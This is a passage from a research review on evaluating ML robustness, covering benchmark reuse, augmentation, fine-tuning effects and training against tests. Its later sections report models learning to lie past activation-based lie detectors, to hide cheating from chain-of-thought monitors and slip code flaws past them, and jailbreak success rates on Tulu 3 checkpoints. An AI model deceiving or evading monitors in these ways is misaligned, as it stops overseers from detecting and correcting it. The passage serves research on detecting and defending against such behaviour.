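A benchmark can therefore contain new countries, new cameras and new animals and still favour the classifier that uses the background. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a sufficient condition for a useful test: the misleading correlation reverses in the shifted data, or becomes weak enough compared with the noise. Models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data then no longer rise together strongly. Salaudeen and colleagues found that the two still do so on most leading benchmarks, and conclude that these are the wrong tests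 for this purpose. The later abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for events that changed the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

Whether a test is "misspecified" depends on what it is for. Users of satellite image models will face images from later years, so if ordinary validation picks the best model for those images, it is adequate for that use. But the criticism does show that a linear trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy on such data is not evidence that a model will hold up when a shortcut stops working. The shortcut does stop working in Colored MNIST, which is also the DomainBed dataset where the choice of model mattered most.

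A good overall score can also hide failures caused by shortcuts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for groups of images on which models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Their size and the recognisable features their images share make them hard to dismiss as chance, although a search through enough subsets will find a few with an unusual pattern.

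A specialised method can greatly improve accuracy on test sets that deliberately break a shortcut. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports accuracy 38.9 points above ordinary training on Waterbirds, where the background misleads the model about the kind of bird, and 49.5 points above it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The method uses a small number of unlabelled images from the target domain, which the DomainBed methods didn't have. Most of the other methods in the comparison did little better than ordinary training, and some did worse. Specialised methods don't guarantee robustness either, so the developer still has to test the result.

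Unlabelled images can also help developers choose a model. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) compare the probabilities a model assigns to an image and to a shifted version of it, and give a higher score to models whose answers agree. They found that using this score to decide when to stop training reduced the harm from shortcuts. The score needs no labels, which is useful for a hospital whose radiologists have no time to label images. But a model that gives every patient the same diagnosis would score very well, so developers also have to check ordinary accuracy.

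### Does one augmentation protect against other changes?

The case for waiting until after training to test robustness also depends on augmentation. If training on rotated and brightened images also prepared a model for fog, noise and a different scanner, the developer could augment heavily and expect the model to do well on the final test.

An early study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018), compared networks with people on twelve kinds of image distortion, using 82,880 human trials, and then trained networks directly on distorted images. The networks outperformed people on the distortions they had trained on but remained poor at others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, didn't help even with uniform noise, which looks much like it.

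Later augmentations mix many alterations and do better on the usual benchmarks. But *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun et al., 2021) found that an augmentation helps most when it resembles the damage in the test images. Several recent augmentations did markedly worse when the same models were tested on new kinds of damage, chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark. The paper also warns against using the extra types of damage that come with ImageNet-C as validation data for choosing an augmentation. They look too similar to the test types, so the results would give a developer little information about robustness to other kinds of damage.

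Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features. A network that has seen every animal in random colours can't rely on colour, so it will do better wherever colour would have misled it. But the procedure doesn't identify which features to remove, so the developer needs some luck to pick the right one. Random colours could protect a tumour classifier against a new hospital's stain, but they wouldn't help with a blurred slide.

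*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach to damaged images and one that consistently improves robustness. The evidence supports augmenting for the changes a developer expects, but not skipping robustness tests for other changes.

### Augmentation and attacks

Ordinary validation can lead a developer to choose a model that is less resistant to attacks. Several newer augmentations were thought to make networks more resistant, but researchers had nearly always tested them together with mirroring, rotation and colour changes. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) tested five of the newer augmentations, both alone and combined with those classical ones. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, and varied the share of altered images from 10% to 100%.

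| Augmentation | Ordinary accuracy | Robustness to attack |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix alone (pastes part of one image into another) | Much better | Much worse |
| Manifold MixUp alone (blends images inside the network) | Much better | Much worse |
| MixUp alone (blends two images and their labels) | Slightly worse | Much worse |
| CutOut alone (blanks out part of the image) | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
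| Mirroring, rotation and colour changes | Much better | Much better |
| CutMix with those classical alterations | Much better | Slightly better |

Each row compares an augmented network with one trained without augmentation. A developer choosing between no augmentation and CutMix on ordinary validation data would choose CutMix and get a network that is much easier to attack. Using CutMix or either version of MixUp on more of the images made the network even less robust. With the classical alterations, the validation score and robustness improved together, but a developer could not have known from the validation score that robustness had improved.

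Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues trace the difference to how jagged the boundary between a network's answers is. They estimate this roughness as

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)\neq f(y_{ij})\big],$$

where $f$ is the network, $x_i$ is one of $s$ test images and the $y_{ij}$ are $n$ random points at a small fixed distance from it. In words, $\hat r$ is the share of small random changes that alter the network's answer. Networks with rougher boundaries were easier to attack. A developer can compute this without labels and without running an attack, so it might serve as a quick first comparison.

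Testing with random changes can't replace an attack. On CIFAR-10, at most about 1% of random changes altered an answer, while deliberate changes left the networks wrong on roughly half the images or more. The attacks that changed every pixel were allowed only an eighth as much change as Rice and colleagues permitted. Augmentation made these networks harder to fool, but not enough to replace adversarial training.

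General measures of quality don't predict robustness to attacks well either. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares the accuracy of vision models under attack with their scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure how closely a model resembles human vision. The average score was only weakly related to robustness. Some individual benchmarks predicted it well, especially several concerned with reliance on texture, but a developer would need to run attacks to find out which ones to trust.

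### Large pre-trained models

Most of this evidence comes from networks that are small by current standards. Training data drawn from a large part of the web includes cows on sand and X-rays from many machines, so ordinary validation might be a more reliable guide to the robustness of models trained on it.

The older results on pre-trained models are mixed. Miller and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on satellite images stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs, the pre-trained networks followed a different line, and weight decay, a routine training setting, affected where they fell. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, by blending its original parameters with those of a version trained further on ImageNet. The blends' sensitivity to certain image changes explained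 their robustness much better than ordinary accuracy did.

Large models still had the problem in tests from 2025. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) examines language models after reinforcement learning. Models with near-maximum scores on standard benchmarks could still do much worse when the researchers changed the type of problem or altered its premises. The study also compares models that specialise in different levels of difficulty. Their average scores were nearly identical, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss that the best model was far ahead of the others on the hardest problems.

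*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) comes closest to an experiment on augmentation for such models. The researchers collected many kinds of misleading correlation in pictures and trained two models that answer questions about images, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They raised the share of misleading pictures in the training data from none to all and tested the models on kinds of correlation they had held back. Accuracy on these unseen kinds rose with the share. The benefit carried over to new shortcuts, which is more than Geirhos and colleagues saw with image noise, probably because the training examples were more varied. But accuracy on ordinary pictures fell, so a developer who validated only on those would have chosen the version trained on no misleading pictures, which was the least robust.

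## Does choosing by a robustness test spoil the test?

A robustness test usually still ranks models well after developers have used it to choose between them, even though it overstates the winner's robustness. Training a model to do well on the test is riskier, because the model may learn to pass without becoming more robust. The objection that a test should not influence the model it measures therefore applies much more strongly to training on the test than to choosing by it.

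### Reporting, choosing and training

Suppose a developer has 1,000 X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital. The developer can score one finished classifier on them and report the result, in which case the X-rays don't influence the classifier. The developer can also score twenty finished classifiers and keep the best, or use the errors on those X-rays in training, so that every step adjusts the classifier to do better on them.

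Training on a robustness test can put far more information about the test into the model than choosing by the test does, because each training step changes millions of numbers in a direction calculated from the test. Choosing one of twenty candidates takes about 4.3 bits, the answers to four or five yes-or-no questions. Training can also create a model that passes because of some quirk in the test, whereas choosing can only return a model that the developer had already made.

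In practice, developers often look at the robustness scores, change something and train again. They test each model after training it, but the settings of later models depend on earlier scores. This is still choosing by the test, and it can spoil the test more than a single choice from a fixed list would.

### How repeated choosing can overfit a test set

When the list of candidates is fixed, one may score well by luck. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon in which researchers test many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne until one seems linked. Researchers who know how many colours they tested can correct for this, just as they can when choosing the best of twenty classifiers. The correction no longer works if earlier results determine what they test next.

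*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues, 2015) shows how bad this can get in an experiment on pure noise. The researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, which were kept out of training. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label strongly enough on both sets and in the same direction, then built a classifier from a majority vote of 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63% on the same holdout, because checking each attribute there, which looks careful, had inflated the score.

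A short calculation explains the extra 13 points. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass both checks by luck. On the holdout, each of them leans towards the right answer by about 0.015 standard deviations, which on its own would give an accuracy of only 50.6%. When 500 attributes vote, their leanings add up 500 times over, while the random noise grows only by the square root of 500. The expected accuracy is therefore

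$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{500\times 0.015}{\sqrt{500}}\right)\approx\Phi(0.34)\approx 0.63,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. Picking a winner from a fixed list could hardly do this much harm. The best of a million independent, useless classifiers would score only about 52.4% on the same holdout. The analyst did worse by asking the holdout about thousands of attributes separately and then combining the answers.

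Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to limit what the analyst learns. Their algorithm compares the training score with the holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the scores are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. With a threshold of four percentage points, the algorithm prevented the overfitting in the experiment. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

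A developer can get some of this protection simply by asking for less detail. Dwork and colleagues point out that if all the earlier answers fit into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ things the analyst could do next. A guarantee for one fixed model can be stretched to cover all of them. For $n$ test images and a permitted failure rate of $\delta$, the margin of error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)+k\ln 2}{2n}}.$$

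Suppose a developer tests twenty models in turn on the same 1,000 images, designing each model after seeing the last result. At 95% confidence, the margin of error grows from 4.3 points for a single model to about 9 points if the developer sees only pass or fail, and 26 points if they see exact scores. These are worst cases, and the error will be far smaller for most developers, but a team that has to reuse a small robustness test has good reason to report only pass or fail.

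### What years of reuse did to ImageNet

For almost ten years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, and often tuned their models on them too. If reusing a test set makes its results unreliable, it should have done so here. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They drew the images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could.

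Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. That looks like overfitting until one compares the rankings. These are five of the ImageNet models:

| Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
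| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Each point that models gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the figure for CIFAR-10 was about 1.7. Later models had more opportunity to benefit from quirks of the old images, because their designers built on years of earlier scores. If such quirks explained their progress, much of it would have disappeared on the new images.

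Recht and colleagues' best explanation for the drop is that their new images were slightly harder. To check labels, they paid workers to select the pictures that showed a given object. They then built three versions of the ImageNet test, all correctly labeled. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average when 73% of workers had selected the typical image, fell by 3.2 points when 85% had, and rose by 2.1 points when 93% had. The new test set was therefore also a robustness test, and the classifiers were not very robust to how people had picked the pictures. Adversarial training didn't help, since a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks did about as well on the new images as its ordinary accuracy predicted.

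The result doesn't show that reusing the test is completely harmless. Recht and colleagues note that reuse could have raised every model's score above its true accuracy by about the same amount. That wouldn't matter to a developer choosing between models, but it would matter to a hospital that requires a minimum accuracy.

They suggest two reasons why reuse did so little visible harm. Researchers may have looked mostly at whether a new model beat the previous best, which reveals little about the test. And models trained in similar ways make many of the same mistakes, so there may have been fewer distinct models to choose from than there were papers. Both reasons could apply to robustness tests, but those are often much smaller. Qi and colleagues' agent, chosen on only 53 questions, did much worse on its test set. I would trust a large robustness test to rank models after years of reuse, but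 not a small one.

### Throwing away the models that fail

Some tests of language models are meant to find hidden faults, such as lying to the user. For these tests, the difference between choosing a model by its results and training it on the test may matter more, because a model can behave well in the cases the test covers and badly elsewhere. Matt MacDermott made this argument in a 2025 essay that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

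MacDermott imagines a developer with many ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one whose aims match what its developers intended. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 aligned models | 90 | 10 |
| 900 misaligned models | 90 | 810 |

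If the developer trains one model at a time and discards each failure, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% for an untested model. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to pay for between five and six full training runs on average.

Now suppose the developer instead penalises failing the test during training. If the test is easy to game, every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour that is just as misaligned but passes. Training may then move each failing model to its neighbour. All 1,000 models would pass but only 100 would be aligned, so passing would give no evidence of alignment. MacDermott thinks this 10% outcome is likely but doesn't claim to prove it, since it depends on the path that training takes, whereas the 50% follows from the arithmetic.

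He compares it to looking for a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find one, but a poster with the sentence and a large cash prize will mostly attract people who looked up the translation.

The calculation isn't specific to alignment. It works equally well for a classifier that is either robust or not, provided that the test can't influence how the developer makes the next candidate. Real developers learn from failures, so their practice is somewhere between only discarding failed candidates and training against the test.

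The answer also depends heavily on the starting numbers. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, discarding models that fail raises the chance of ending up with an aligned one to only 2%. Even the better test would raise it to only about 8%, after nine runs on average. Adding tests helps if they make different mistakes. In the original example, a model that passes two independent tests of the same quality has a 90% chance of being aligned, but only 9% of models would pass both, so the developer would need about eleven runs on average.

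### When the attempts are alike, and when training may be better

One reader objected that the attempts are unlikely to be independent. If alignment is easy, many of the ideas will work, and if it is hard, perhaps none will. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is back to 10%, because the failure is as much evidence against the ideas as the pass is for them. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get one that does, even if none of the models is aligned.

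MacDermott replied that even if alignment is easy, some ideas will fail, so testing would still be useful. That is fair, but the objection still means that whoever judges the final model needs to know how many earlier models failed and how similar they were, because the pass alone can be very misleading.

A published reply to MacDermott's essay challenges the idea that training on the test must be worse. It starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a passing model is aligned:

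$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

Training on the test usually lowers the first ratio on the right, since more misaligned models pass. But it might also raise the second by producing more aligned models. Suppose it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and makes the test useless. The developer then has a 60% chance of an aligned model after one run, compared with 50% after five or six runs if they discard models that fail. If training on the test raises the share only to 30%, discarding is better for a developer who can afford the extra runs.

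According to the reply, the first case is most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fool the test and its values may still be easy to shape. This is also a reason to discard models earlier, before the developer has paid for the whole run. Both essays rest on assumptions, though, and only experiments can show how much training on a test raises the share of good models.

### Training with a lie detector

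Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran such an experiment at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and reported it in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built 65,000 examples, each with a user's question about something in the model's instructions, a truthful answer and a lie. In one, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the instructions mention that the app recently showed unsuitable content to children.

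Researchers trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples. The detector uses a language model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes an answer. For the other 95%, they simulated cheap human labellers, who tend to prefer lies they don't notice. These simulated labellers preferred the lie about 73% of the time when the detector missed it, but strongly preferred the truth when the detector caught the lie. Training on these preferences therefore rewarded honesty only to the extent that the detector caught lies.

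Cundy and Gleave trained some models by reinforcement learning and others by preference optimisation on the fixed pairs. Three of the resulting models show the range of outcomes on 100 prompts:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the training examples | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Preference optimisation | 82% | 15% |

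Under reinforcement learning, lying rose abruptly to over 85% of answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. Under preference optimisation, the lying rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors, probably because the model never got to try out answers and see which ones escaped detection. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original, honest model brought lying close to zero, while a weak penalty left about 90% of answers as undetected lies.

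These results suggest that MacDermott's view of training is too pessimistic when the detector is good. Catching about 90% of lies instead of about 70% meant wrongly flagging only 1% of truthful answers, up from 0.1%. But the 93% is not a fair estimate of the effect of training on a detector alone, because the labellers rewarded undetected lies throughout, which doesn't happen in MacDermott's example.

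The detector also still partly worked after training. The model that lied 93% of the time mostly scored below the alarm threshold, but many of its answers still scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, strong penalties for drifting from an honest model, and additional monitors not used in training.

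### Detectors that change with the model

A detector may be easy to game because it stays the same while the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed detectors with repeatedly updated ones, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. Unlike Cundy and Gleave, the researchers ran their detectors on the model being trained and penalised it directly whenever a probe fired.

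With fixed probes for harmful content, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept complying with harmful requests, whereas updated probes reduced compliance. Updated probes for dishonesty raised a 14-billion-parameter model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The score came from 100 prompts that pressed the model to contradict its beliefs. The researchers also used this score to pick the checkpoint, so the gains are probably a little inflated, but luck in that choice is unlikely to explain all of even the smallest gain, 16 points.

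This resembles the difference between training on a stored set of adversarial images and training on fresh ones. In both cases, a model can more easily do well without becoming robust when the examples stay the same.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had expected regular updating to work better but worried that it would leave nothing for later probes to find. In these experiments, new probes trained from scratch afterwards could still separate honest from dishonest text, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. For harmful text, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The new probes learned from the same kind of labelled text as the old ones, so these results are better evidence that the models still represent the distinction than that a probe would catch every lie they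 might tell.

Models that passed the probes also didn't always behave as intended. The models trained against harmfulness almost never refused outright. Instead, they often changed the subject or produced garbled text, which is safer than giving instructions for a bomb but not what most developers want. The model trained for honesty kept giving coherent answers.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

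Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model, called a monitor, can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found plans to cheat. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts that the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. The monitor no longer reliably caught the cheating, as MacDermott's argument would predict.

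Josh Levy objected that the monitor saw only the model's reasoning, not its actions, such as edits to the code. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by hiding its plan, and a monitor that saw everything might have made honest work the easier option. An experiment by Anthropic gives this some support. The researchers rewarded a model for inserting flaws in code without alerting a monitor. The model learned to use its reasoning to get past either a monitor of the finished code or a monitor of its reasoning, but not both together.

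*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation. It divides the reward into a part for the final answer and a part for the written reasoning. The two conflict if the model can earn the first only by doing something that the second penalises it for writing down. Rewarding the model whenever its code passes the tests, even by cheating, while penalising any mention of cheating creates such a conflict. Rewarding the model for reasoning in capital letters doesn't create one, because it can describe a plan to cheat just as clearly in capitals.

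Researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks, one involving hidden flaws in code and the other tracking coin flips. Monitoring became much less effective when the rewards conflicted, but not otherwise. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which may explain why some earlier studies found no harm. A developer can check for such a conflict before training starts, at least when it is clear what the final answer is rewarded for.

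*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training on some tests and keeping others for evaluation. The reserved tests should fail in different ways from the ones used in training, since a test with the same weaknesses would miss the same faults. Developers apply the same reasoning when they choose a classifier using data from one hospital and test it on data from another.

Keeping a test out of training takes some care. OpenAI had a policy against scoring models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, but in 2026 an automated search showed that it had accidentally scored the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability, but OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which affected 8%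 of reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about releasing the models. The remaining concern is about rare behaviour. If a model mentioned wanting power in one of every thousand affected episodes and scored worse each time, it could learn to stop saying so, and an average measure of monitorability would barely change.

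## Does robustness measured early survive later training?

Robustness measured early often doesn't survive later training. Further training can remove a checkpoint's robustness, add robustness it lacked, or change which of two candidates is more robust. An early score is therefore weak evidence about the deployed model, although it can still help a developer decide what to train next. How weak the evidence is depends on the kind of robustness, the starting model and the kind of training that follows.

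### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a different set of data, usually a smaller and narrower one. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers on familiar and shifted photographs after every epoch of fine-tuning. A model can do well on shifted photographs because it is a better classifier overall, or because it loses less accuracy than other classifiers when the photographs change. The researchers wanted to measure only the second advantage.

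They started from the line that relates models' accuracy on familiar data to their accuracy on shifted data. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with familiar accuracy $x$. For ImageNet and the new version of it that Recht and colleagues collected, the fitted line is

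$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x)=0.9225\,\text{logit}(x)-0.4896,\qquad \text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

A model that gets 70% of the old photographs right should get about 57% of the new ones. If it instead gets 60% of the new ones, its effective robustness is about three points. Andreassen and colleagues describe models above one point as exceedingly rare.

In networks with large-scale pre-training, this extra robustness rose during fine-tuning, peaked partway through and then faded. On the new ImageNet photographs, it was gone by the end. Networks trained from scratch never had a significant amount. The pattern hardly depended on the learning rate, or on whether the researchers trained the whole network or only its last layer. Larger and more varied pre-training data gave a higher peak. In the version published in 2022, Andreassen and colleagues stress that the loss depends on the type of distribution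 shift. On ObjectNet and on a set of drawings, paintings and other renderings, some effective robustness remained at the end, and they don't know why.

Accuracy on both kinds of photograph kept rising while effective robustness disappeared. For example, a checkpoint might score 70% on familiar photographs and 60% on shifted ones, three points above the line, while the finished model scores 80% and 69%, exactly on the line. The finished model has lost its advantage over other models with the same accuracy on familiar photographs, but most users would still prefer it because its accuracy on shifted photographs is nine points higher than the checkpoint's.

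That advantage would be worth keeping if a developer could combine it with high accuracy. At its peak, the best of these models correctly classified 237 of the roughly 2,400 ImageNet photographs that every standard model in the comparison got wrong. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve the advantage, including mixing the pre-training images into the fine-tuning data so that the network would retain what it had learned from them. When one network was fine-tuned without those images, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing them in kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63% but didn't improve its effective robustness. Training only on difficult examples improved effective robustness but held down ordinary accuracy.

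### Attacking an image model every fifty steps

A model's resistance to attack can fall in absolute terms during fine-tuning. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took an image model pre-trained on 14 million photographs and fine-tuned it in seven ways on several datasets. They tested its resistance to attack every 50 steps for the first 700 steps and less often after that. Testing once per epoch, as is standard, would have missed much of the early change.

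On Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for most of the methods. Accuracy under attack climbed to about 25% around step 400, then fell steadily to about 10%. A developer who tested at step 400 and trained to the end would have measured two and a half times the final model's robustness. The early rise is expected, because a model has to be able to recognise an object before it can recognise it under attack. The later fall occurred to some extent on all five datasets tested under attack, and was mildest on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories the pre-training had fully covered.

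Li and colleagues think the model first draws on sturdy features from pre-training and later picks up many weak clues that improve accuracy but are easy to disturb. They sketch this with a classifier that has $d$ weak clues. Each leans towards the right answer by an average of $\eta$, with random noise of standard deviation 1. If fine-tuning changes $k$ of the weights, 99% accuracy requires

$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{d+k}} .$$

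With 10,000 clues, the required lean falls from 0.0233 when fine-tuning changes almost nothing to 0.0165 when it changes every weight. The model can then reach the same accuracy with clues about 30% weaker, so an attacker can reverse each one with a smaller push. This reasoning motivates the experiments, but it has not been tested as an explanation of the curves.

The decline differs from robust overfitting because nobody trained these models to resist attacks, so any robustness they had was a side effect. The researchers also used only one kind of attack and allowed it an eighth of the pixel change that Rice and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10. Even the peak of 25% is therefore low robustness against a weak attack.

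Li and colleagues studied ordinary shifts by fine-tuning the model on one style of image, such as clip art, and testing it on others, such as sketches. Here, by contrast, accuracy on the other styles rose along with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. Fine-tuning every parameter worked best on unfamiliar styles, with an average peak accuracy of 73%, and training only the last layer worked worst, at 61%. Both methods gave a poor trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack. An early test on shifted data can therefore remain roughly valid even when later training invalidates an early test under attack.

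### When the best starting model ends up among the worst

If every candidate lost the same amount of robustness in later training, a developer could still use an early test to rank them. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found a case where the ranking reverses. They used eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, damaged photographs and objects seen from odd angles. They fine-tuned a model on one variant, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for all eight.

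The models below have the same architecture but different pre-training data. All had also been trained on the standard ImageNet photographs before the experiment. The changes are in percentage points of average accuracy on the shifted test sets.

| Pre-training data | Accuracy on shifted data before fine-tuning | Change after plain fine-tuning | Change after training only the last layer | Change after averaging old and new parameters |
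|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (about 1 million images) | 42% | +1.3 | +0.7 | +3.6 |
| ImageNet-21K (14 million) | 57% | −5.5 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI's collection (400 million) | 61% | −38.0 | −2.0 | −18.1 |
| LAION-2B (2 billion) | 60% | −38.1 | −2.0 | −21.6 |

The LAION-2B model was about 18 points better on shifted data than the ImageNet-1K model before fine-tuning, but about 20 points worse after plain fine-tuning. A developer who chose the starting model by its early robustness would have picked one of the two whose robustness collapsed. With plain fine-tuning, the ImageNet-21K model would have been the best choice of the four, although it was not the most robust before fine-tuning and did not have the best change in robustness.

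It is still unexplained why models with the most pre-training are affected most, but Hwang and colleagues ruled out some explanations. The collapsing models didn't learn the new data faster than the others, so simple overfitting doesn't explain the collapse. Unusual image styles don't explain it either, because fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs caused a similar collapse. The size of the fine-tuning set mattered. When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on small samples of ImageNet's own training photographs, accuracy fell on shifted photographs and even on ordinary ones, and it fell most with the smallest samples.

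Differences in training data may explain why Li and colleagues found that accuracy on unfamiliar styles holds up during fine-tuning, while Hwang's experiments showed some severe losses. Li and colleagues used a model pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and fairly large fine-tuning sets, and models with that pre-training lost little in Hwang's experiments too. The severe losses occurred in models pre-trained on hundreds of millions of images and then fine-tuned on a small set, which is a common combination in practice.

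### Attacking Tulu 3 after each stage

A later stage of a language model's training can also undo robustness that an earlier one added. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested this on Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage. They attacked every checkpoint with three published jailbreak methods (GCG, PAIR and JailBroken), using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each attack had up to ten queries per request and stopped at the first success.

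| Checkpoint | Success rate of GCG | Success rate of PAIR | Success rate of JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, after pre-training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After preference optimisation | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the most robust checkpoint, but the later stages undid much of its benefit. Testing only that checkpoint would have underestimated the success of the three attacks on the final model by 23, 37 and 40 points. The base model's score would have been just as misleading, overestimating the attacks' success because nobody had yet trained the model to refuse.

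Success rates also don't measure how much work an attack takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation JailBroken needed, on average, before half the requests had succeeded. This fell from about 52 trillion operations after supervised fine-tuning to 41 trillion after preference optimisation and 26 trillion after reinforcement learning, so the final model took about half as much computation to break as the version two stages earlier.

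The researchers repeated each attack with ten random seeds, and the 95% intervals extend at most three percentage points either side. A second set of 100 requests gave almost the same pattern, with success rates of 34%, 40% and 51% after supervised fine-tuning and 58%, 78% and 88% at the end of training. The two sets share some requests, so this is only partly an independent check. More importantly, the intervals cover variation between attacks but not between training runs. The study tested one model family with one checkpoint per stage, so it can't show whether preference optimisation usually weakens a model or only did so in this run.

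Success also depended on an automated judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that read each prompt and answer. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR started with a request about downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth query, it had turned this into a request for a guide to sharing open-source software. The model provided the guide, and the judge wrongly counted the answer as a successful attack. If a model becomes more helpful from one stage to the next, errors like this could make it look less robust under PAIR. They are less likely to explain the rise from 50% to 90% under JailBroken, which keeps the original request.

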